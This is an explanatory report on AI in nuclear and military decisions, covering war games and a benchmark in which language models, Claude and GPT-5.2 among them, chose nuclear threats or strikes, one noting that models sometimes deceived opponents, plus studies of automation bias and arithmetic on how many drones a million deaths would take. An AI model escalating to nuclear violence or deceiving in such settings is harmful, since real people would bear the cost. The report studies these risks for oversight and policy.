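Payne's scoring gave the models another reason to escalate. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright, and at a deadline the side with more territory won. Nuclear exchanges wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose full-scale war in the same turn.

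One of Claude's games against itself shows how much the rules could reward aggression. On turn 5, one side was 3.95 points behind and close to losing. On turn 7, it threatened its opponent's cities while the opponent threatened military forces. The first threat was worth 850 and the second 350, and the gap was large enough to win the whole game. Real crises have no rule that gives victory to the side making the bigger threat, and a leader who threatens to destroy cities may start a war.

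Another rule made early nuclear use more valuable. Threats at 850 and 950 counted as only 350 toward territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne intended this to keep empty threats from winning games, but it also meant that a small nuclear strike increased the value of later threats.

Under this scoring, a concession was close to a forfeit, so it is less surprising that no model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. Payne calls this result "somewhat alarming". The closest they came was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. The written scenarios also discouraged restraint. In one, backing down would drive away allies. In the first-strike scenario, the text given to each model included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action".

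Still, the rules did not force the models to be violent. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in games without deadlines, even as it lost them. In the first-strike scenario, Claude opened one game by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions because it judged the intelligence about an enemy attack too uncertain to act on. A similar doubt stopped Stanislav Petrov from reporting an attack in 1983. Claude later escalated and won. Leaders in real crises also fear losing allies, territory or office, so a game without such pressure would also be unrealistic. But Payne's games don't show whether a model escalates because it is inclined to or because the rules make escalation sensible.

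### A benchmark with much lower figures

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Scale AI, an American AI company, published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test in which no model wins. It uses 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the rest deal with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

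In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Claude never chose nuclear use. Gemini chose it more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also had the highest rate of choosing no escalation, at 58%. Random choice would have produced a nuclear option 40% of the time, so all eight models avoided these options to some extent.

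The advice depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do rely more on nuclear threats. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller sample of written explanations, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This sensitivity might be useful for predicting what Pakistan will do, but a Pakistani leader seeking advice might just hear existing policy repeated.

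Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had less effect. They raised the nuclear share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They made no significant difference to the other five models.

The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. Each model answered each prompt five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Part of this variation comes from the test, which shuffled the order of the options and ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. Less randomness would probably make the answers more consistent,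 but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

Other studies have found similar instability. An earlier CSIS benchmark on foreign-policy decisions, from 2025, found that models differed widely and their recommendations depended on the country involved. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A model that is cautious in one area may not be in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

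The multiple-choice format is limited because it offers four kinds of force but only one kind of restraint, with no option to consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, the alternatives they gave mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

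### Why the figures differ

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached 450 or higher in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its benchmark answers. Since the model was the same, the gap must come mainly from differences between the tests.

Much of it is a matter of counting. Payne counts games, in which the two sides made an average of 31 moves between them, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A small chance per move becomes a large chance per game. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one strike would be:

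*1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%*

At 10% per move it would be about 96%. Moreover, Payne's "tactical use" includes threats against cities, which the benchmark would count as threats.

Moves in a game depend on earlier ones, though. A threat from one side makes the next decision harder for the other, and Payne's models faced an opponent that was trying to win and sometimes deceived them. In the benchmark, a model makes one decision and the test ends before anyone responds, so it misses how a crisis can build up, which is the danger that most concerns writers on escalation. Payne's games include that buildup, but their accidents and scoring may exaggerate it. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models, because its figures come from far more answers and a more controlled test, while the games are more useful for finding ways things could go wrong.

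Neither study tested a system that an army uses. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and would more often summarise intelligence or compare plans than choose between peace and nuclear war. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues oppose it. Any influence would therefore pass through officers, who might not follow the advice. Jensen and colleagues also worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal.

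### Where the escalation comes from

Ankit Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, think people have drawn the wrong lessons from such games. They argue that war games exist to study human judgement, and can show, for example, what intelligence a player ignores or whether working in a team makes people more aggressive. A game between two models provides data about models but little evidence about how people would behave in a crisis.

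This objection seriously weakens some of Payne's conclusions, such as his suggestion that his results challenge the theory of a nuclear taboo, a deep-rooted norm against using nuclear weapons. Models have never feared for their lives, so their behavior is poor evidence about a norm among people. But the objection does not affect his findings about the models themselves, and Panda and Reddie accept that such games can be useful for studying models. If governments consult models, the models' behavior will matter whether or not it resembles that of humans.

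Panda and Reddie trace those habits to the text that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer discuss how to calm a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the internet. A model could therefore learn a more warlike picture of nuclear decisions than the people who make them would recognise. Panda and Reddie urge strategists to write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

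They offer this as a plausible explanation but have not tested it. It cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline than in games without one, although it had learned from the same text in both cases. The text might supply arguments for both force and restraint, and the situation might determine which ones the model uses. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint may instead have come from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, and that extreme pressure could then overcome that restraint. Panda and Reddie attribute almost the opposite view to him, that such training makes models escalate.

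In September 2026, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, replied that nobody yet knows what causes AI models to escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game in which models led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The models set their own aims and could make any move they liked. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

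League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation, and not some tendency in the model. They ran each version only a few times, however, and say that this is far too few to decide the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since it had no menu of moves and, at first, no assigned goal. Combining the two sets of results shows what is missing:

| | Model sets its own goals | Game assigns a goal |
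|---|---|---|
| Model can make any move | No nuclear attacks (League and Dawson) | Nuclear attacks (League and Dawson) |
| Model chooses from a menu | Neither study tested this | Nuclear attacks in most games (Payne) |

The pattern fits their suspicion, but the two studies differed in many other ways, including their scenarios and scoring. Training text may also play a part. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing history instead of responding to events in the game.

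### The experiment that would settle it

League and Dawson propose to run all four combinations in the table with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. If nuclear attacks are common only when the game assigns a goal, the goal is responsible. If they are common only when the model picks from a menu, the model is choosing them because they are listed. If they are about equally common in all four versions, the cause is probably the model or something else the versions share. A few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs of each version, attack rates of 40% and 60% would differ by nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

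A few additions would also settle the argument over Payne's rules. Researchers could repeat the runs with accidents switched off, and with scoring that treats any nuclear war as a defeat for both sides. They would also need to test several models, because repeating the runs with one model doesn't remove its bias. League and Dawson compare that bias to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which gives the same wrong weight even if the steak is weighed a hundred times.

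Even then, nobody would know whether a model's advice makes a crisis more dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign teams of officers to play the same nuclear crisis with or without that advice, and compare how often each group used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues showed that experts will take part in such games, but their 48 teams would be enough to detect only a very large effect. If 10% of teams used nuclear weapons without the advice and 20% with it, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

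## Does keeping a human in the decision prevent disaster?

Sceptics of the military danger rely heavily on the fact that a person, not a program, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Those who fear military AI mostly accept this, but think the person may do little more than approve what software has already worked out. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias and short deadlines turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, argues that easier statistical prediction makes human judgement more valuable in war. Both could be right, because officers could have less time for judgement when they most need it.

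Experiments with cadets and soldiers have found less blind trust in AI than pessimists expect. But the participants were mostly identifying or approving targets, which is very different from responding to a nuclear alert.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are recent. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Chris McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would do that. The Biden administration included a version of the promise in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at Biden's National Security Council,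 considers it a win that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, though he would not call it an agreement.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made a statement of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Statement | What it says |
|---|---|---|
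| United States | Report on nuclear policy, May 2026 | A human stays "in the loop" when officials inform and carry out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Political leaders keep control of nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022 | Humans stay in control of, and involved in, every step critical to a decision on nuclear use |
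| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons and bear ultimate responsibility |
| Russia | Report on nuclear policy, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Pakistan supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges others to endorse it |

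None of these statements is a treaty commitment. A summit in Seoul in September 2024 adopted similar language, but Fortune (2024) reported that the document was not legally binding and that China did not sign it. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, adds that the 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a nuclear pledge, which was later dropped. In its report, which Kimball quotes, Russia calls its reliance on human judgement an "immutable constant" as technology advances. But the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

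### What the promises leave out

The Pentagon considers a human "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but does not have to approve it. Neither definition covers how the person came to believe that an attack was necessary.

In a nuclear alert, one program might identify an object as a missile, a second might summarise intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and a third might rank possible responses. The president would then choose from a shortlist, perhaps three of the 40 responses the third program had considered. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, worries about such shortlists. The US–China statement would permit them, since it covers only the final decision. The American promise also covers "informing" the president, but an official could arguably satisfy that by reading the software's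 summary and passing it on.

Some of this gap is deliberate, because McGuire wanted to leave room for AI in early warning. The command in charge of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helped interpret large amounts of data. That could mean anything from missile warning to routine analysis, and the pledges do not distinguish between them.

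American policy has a similar gap for conventional war. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive therefore applies to a drone that picks and attacks a target by itself, but not to a program that recommends the same target to an officer. Policymakers have paid little attention to such software because they assume it leaves human judgement intact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the program has already shaped the decision by the time it reaches the officer.

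### What soldiers do with a machine's advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was often hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

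In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed the task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done it in 2022. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9%, which appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those when the AI was right.

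The cadets clearly deferred less, but the study does not show why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. Once Kahn and colleagues separated the cadets from the public, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its mistakes.

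The study provides good evidence about accepting bad AI advice, but little about rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and for the cadets they counted 516 rounds. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and only four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there would have been about 524 rounds with any AI advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of these. The cadets' figure therefore seems to include many who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

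A larger study found more direct evidence of distrust of AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the study in August in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). The abstract reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage, and says that explanations from the system reduced the aversion. It does not give the size of these effects.

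Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one study.

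Soldiers may trust software less than they trust human analysts and still not check its recommendations carefully. Suppose they approve 90% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 80% of those that software recommends. Researchers would record this as aversion to the software, even though the soldiers approved most of the strikes it recommended.

This may help explain the contrast with reports from Gaza. Responsible Statecraft cites *+972 Magazine*'s claim that Israeli officers took only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of hasty approvals were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, the main danger came from the orders, because an officer who distrusts the software may still approve its targets if the rules require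 it.

Another experiment found no measurable effect of AI advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short films to 81 Australian cadets in 2024. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot a person who might be carrying a weapon, a phone or a camera. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those an AI system would produce. Neither kind made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The sample was also too small to rule out a large effect. In one set of films, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about a third in the odds of a correct decision to a 50% increase.

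The older war games sometimes cited in this debate tested whether knowing about a rival's AI changes experienced players' decisions, not whether players defer to advice from their own AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that the think tank ran in early 2023 for 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with a nuclear rival. One group knew how advanced the rival's AI was and the other did not. The groups' first responses did not differ significantly, and most players combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. With only about 15 people in each group, however, the games had only about an 80% chance of detecting even a difference as large as 25% against 75%.

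More recent CSIS work, which Yasir Atalan described to the *Independent*, bears more directly on the question. He said that AI advice to escalate changed military officers' decisions. That suggests more deference than the other studies found, and on choices closer to those that could widen a war. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a study with a known design and sample. The changed decisions also don't necessarily show automation bias, since good advice should sometimes change an officer's decision. To identify bias, a study would have to show that officers followed the advice when they had good reason to reject it.

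### When people defer and when they refuse

These results are compatible if people's trust in AI depends on the situation, including what they have heard about the system. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when Kahn and colleagues described the source as well tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the source was AI or human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of well-judged trust. But in the experiment, the source described as well tested was just as likely to be wrong as the one described as still in testing. If a supplier exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested its product, soldiers who responded like the cadets would trust the product too much.

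A system's good record may have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but people might therefore miss more of those that remained.

People seem more likely to reject software's recommendations when the stakes are high, at least if the obvious harm would come from acting. The Israeli personnel were most averse to the software's recommendations when a strike threatened many civilians. People may also rely less on software when they can see the evidence for themselves, as the Australian cadets could.

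In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful explanation would help an officer notice that a recommendation is wrong. If explanations only make officers more willing to approve strikes, they could make the system more dangerous.

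The effect of time pressure is much less certain than advocates suggest. The West Point participants had only seconds for their first answer, but the analysis of their mistakes covers only the easier rounds, so it doesn't show whether deference grows with time pressure. The effect of experience is also largely untested. The cadets are future officers with little or no experience of command, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers.

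### When the machine is right that there is no attack

In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the system.

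Officers at a nuclear warning centre could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose that ordinary sensors produce 100 false alarms over many years, and that new software correctly identifies 95 of them as harmless. If the officers always accept the software's assessments, five false alarms remain. If they reject half of its correct assessments, about 52 remain, and about half the benefit is lost.

Some sceptics argue that AI will make nuclear warning safer by filtering out errors, while others argue that people will overrule AI when it is wrong. Officers would have to trust the AI in the first case and doubt it in the second, so both arguments hold only if officers can tell when it is wrong. Stanislav Petrov recognised a false missile warning in 1983, but he had specific reasons to doubt it.

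Fear could make people trust an AI too much and too little in the same crisis. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people more readily accept AI output that fits what they already expect. Officers who expected an attack might believe a false warning and dismiss a correct reassurance. An average rate of deference would not show this pattern, because the officers would accept some advice and reject some, even though every mistake pushed them towards war.

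### From identifying targets to a nuclear alert

None of these experiments reproduces a nuclear alert, and they differ from one in ways that could make deference to the machine either more or less likely. The West Point participants could compare each aircraft with a printed guide. An officer in a warning centre cannot see the missile and can only compare one instrument's output with another's, which probably makes deference more likely. The AI at West Point was also wrong about half the time. Operators of a real warning system that had been right every day for years would have much more reason to trust it when it failed.

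If people become more sceptical of AI as the likely number of civilian deaths rises, they might be most sceptical when millions of lives are at risk. But an officer who turns down an airstrike can often order it later, whereas a president who ignores a real nuclear attack might lose the chance to respond. Launching and waiting would both look terrible, so the caution that soldiers showed over collateral damage might not carry over to nuclear decisions.

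A nuclear warning would also normally pass through several people, while the West Point participants worked alone. If three officers each had an 8.3% chance of accepting a false warning and judged it independently, the chance of all three accepting it would be 0.083³, or about one in 1,750. If they all relied on the same display and the second and third followed the first, the chance would still be 8.3%. Additional people therefore provide much more protection if they have different information and feel free to disagree.

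### Rules for the advice as well as the decision

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. They propose that commanders name one person as accountable for each attack that involves AI recommendations, that operators review every AI-generated target at each stage, and that the software keep records people can inspect. They also call for legal reviews, better testing and more training. The reviews would take time, and an army that adopted the software for speed would be tempted to shorten them.

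Careful review would also not limit the scale of a war. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or attack everything the law allowed. With AI, officers could judge every target correctly and still cause far more destruction. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest presuming AI-assisted strikes illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing them only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, and he does not claim to know whether armies without the software would show more restraint.

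For nuclear weapons, Kimball proposes physically separating AI-assisted warning systems from launch authority and keeping AI out of the selection of nuclear targets. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* adds that leaders should know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the time and authority to ignore them. Governments could fairly easily label AI assessments and protect officers who disagree with them. Giving leaders more time would be harder, because rules about software don't change how quickly a missile arrives. Kimball therefore also wants nuclear powers to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would let leaders wait to find out whether a warning was real.

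## Could autonomous drones or cyberattacks kill on a mass scale?

An officer can reject a target that software recommends, but an autonomous weapon chooses its own target after launch, when people may be unable to stop it. An autonomous hacking program could choose its own targets in a similar way inside a computer network. Drones can kill people and hackers can cut off electricity, but there is dispute over whether either kind of attack could kill a million people.

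Autonomous drones could kill a million people, but probably only if a government built millions of them and used them against people with weak defences. The claim that cyberattacks could kill that many is more speculative. AI has become much better at breaking into networks, but no cyberattack has come close to killing a million people, and whether one could would depend on how long people went without power, water or medical care.

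### One person and a million weapons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on autonomous weapons since 2013, worries mainly that they would let a few people do what used to take an army. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) points out that a million rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, with a huge organisation behind those soldiers. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell imagines armed drones so small that a shipping container could hold a million. One person could launch them all at once, because none would need a supervisor. He calls the scenario speculative, but says that a weapon that lets someone kill a million people by typing a command is plainly a weapon of mass destruction.

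Russell also thinks such weapons would be tempting to use. They could kill every man of fighting age in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings undamaged. A war could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing a line as clear as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Kallenborn (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* He defines a swarm as a group of drones that share information and adjust their behaviour in response, and he thinks a very large one would have to choose its own targets because people could not keep up. Software could not reliably tell a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a rake, so the swarm would kill indiscriminately, as chemical and biological weapons do. He and Russell disagree about how selective these weapons would be, but a government that wanted to kill everyone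 in a city would not need them to be.

A weapon can count as a weapon of mass destruction without being able to kill a million people. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn gives one or two thousand casualties as examples of where the threshold might lie. He accepts that drone swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and would be a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a deterrent, because so many defences against them exist.

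### Scharre's objections

Russell helped make the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them. Paul Scharre, who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, called the film science fiction in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found doubtful or fanciful: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre pointed out that the American government was already working on ways to jam and shoot down small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. But he accepted that nobody could prevent terrorists from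 turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

*The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reproduces the opposing case that once one operator can launch thousands of drones, production will rise sharply, and governments may be slow to find a cheap defence that covers a wide area. Britain had every reason to stop German bombers in the Second World War, yet its defences were still poor after 40,000 sorties against its cities. The warning about defences is fair, but the Blitz killed roughly 43,000 civilians, about one for each sortie, which also shows how hard it is to kill a million people with conventional explosives.

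Cities are also harder to protect than military bases. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, argues in *Lawfare* that governments cannot spread secret military equipment across a city or put it in the back of police cars. He calls defending cities a hard research problem and wants governments to start working on it before they need the defences.

### What the war in Ukraine has settled

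Scharre's doubt about mass production now looks wrong, at least for cheap drones in general. Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV ("first-person view") drones alone in 2026, according to Ukraine's General Staff, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. However, both countries build their drones as battlefield weapons, not to massacre civilians.

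Drones have become deadly even without much autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry says they killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). In September they caused about 70% of Russian losses. These are Ukrainian figures, and Ukrainian units have a reason to claim as many hits as possible because each verified hit earns them points towards new equipment. The ministry says it has every hit on video, but the Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026) says outsiders cannot verify Ukraine's casualty totals. British figures are similar. Forces News' *Drone kills* reports a Ministry of Defence estimate of 415,000 Russians killed or gravely injured in 2025, and says attack drones now cause as many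 as 80% of casualties.

Scharre was right that defences work, though not well enough to make drones harmless. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, estimated that 60–80% of FPV strikes failed to destroy their targets, largely because of jamming and added armour. Jamming may have disabled up to three-quarters of the drones both sides used in 2024.

Neither army has tested the central claim in Russell's argument, that one person could control a vast number of weapons. OSW reported in October 2025 that software could guide some Ukrainian drones over the last few hundred metres, which made jamming useless at that stage, but that poor video often kept the software from identifying the target. Ukraine was testing drones that could find and attack vehicles by themselves. A person still decided whether to strike, although OSW expected that to change. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in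 December 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled and did not work together at all. He expects cooperative swarms over the next several decades.

One of the best ways to counter jamming is to control drones through fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. This has made drones less autonomous, because each one still needs a pilot. Russia began using FPV drones of this kind in 2024, and they helped it drive Ukrainian forces out of its Kursk region the following year.

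Autonomy matters most to an attacker who wants to strike without warning. Suppose a government has 1.25 million drones and each of its pilots can launch ten a day. About 4,200 pilots could use them all in a month, and a large army could supply that many. To launch them all in the same hour, the government would need software that could fly them without pilots. A slower attack would give people time to flee, hide or fight back, and other countries time to intervene.

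### How many drones a million deaths would take

The number of drones depends on how many hit a person and how many of those hits kill:

*drones needed = deaths ÷ (share that hit × share of hits that kill)*

Russell says a weapon that works 80% of the time meets military standards. At that rate, if each working drone kills one person, killing a million people would take 1.25 million drones (1,000,000 ÷ 0.8).

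Results in Ukraine have been much worse than that. Russia launched about 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026, and Ukraine launched about 50% more, or roughly 450,000, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Most of Ukraine's drones were probably not aimed at people. Soldiers made up about 17% of the targets that Ukrainian drones hit in May, judging by the defence minister's figures in tportal's *Kijev se pohvalio brojkama koje ne idu u prilog Kremlju* (2026). The share was about 30% for Ukraine's specialised drone force, according to *Russia's losses have exceeded its mobilization numbers for fifth consecutive month* (2026).

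If launches followed the same pattern as hits, Ukraine launched between 79,000 and 134,000 drones at soldiers in June. *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026) reports 27,072 casualties for that month, so between 20% and 34% of those drones killed or wounded someone. That is close to OSW's estimated success rate of 20–40%, which was based on different evidence.

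Estimates of the share of casualties who die differ more. Euromaidan Press puts Russia's losses in June at about 39,300, of whom potentially 26,200, or two-thirds, were killed. But Antena 3's *Ucraina a ridicat un „zid de drone” împotriva armatei ruse* (2026) cites a German researcher's estimate of about 9,000 deaths a month from all causes, based on compensation paid to soldiers' families. That would be 23% of the same losses.

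| Assumption | Drones that hit a person | Hits that kill | Drones for a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's military standard, with every hit fatal | 80% | 100% | 1.25 million |
| OSW's best rate, higher estimate of deaths | 40% | 67% | 3.75 million |
| OSW's worst rate, higher estimate of deaths | 20% | 67% | 7.5 million |
| OSW's worst rate, lower estimate of deaths | 20% | 23% | About 22 million |

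The lower rows probably overstate the number of drones needed to kill unprepared civilians, who have no jammers or body armour. But civilians would go indoors once an attack began, and small drones are much less dangerous to people behind walls. Later drones might also hit people who were already dead, so killing the last few hundred thousand could take far more than killing the first few hundred thousand.

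In all but the last two rows, the number of drones is within the 7 million that Ukraine planned to make in 2026, so an industrial state could already build enough. It could probably afford them too. In 2024 the Ukrainian government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones at an average of about $1,700 each, according to OSW's figures. At that price 7.5 million would cost about $13 billion, less than the $18.5 billion that Ukraine set aside for drones in its 2025 budget. Fully autonomous models might cost more at first.

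The film's arithmetic is much less plausible. Its fictional manufacturer offers to wipe out half a city for $25 million. To kill half of a city of a million people at Russell's 80% rate, an attacker would need 625,000 drones, so each could cost no more than $40.

### Who could build and use them

A terrorist group could not hide production on this scale, because ordering millions of motors and cameras would attract attention. More than 160 companies make FPV drones in Ukraine, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), and they still depend on foreign suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that nearly all of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war and that the share had fallen to about 38% by 2025.

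Using the drones also takes an organisation. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says "a whole machine must work behind" each pilot who kills someone (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, 2026). That machine includes surveillance and electronic warfare. An autonomous swarm would need fewer pilots, but somebody would still have to store, charge, arm and transport the drones.

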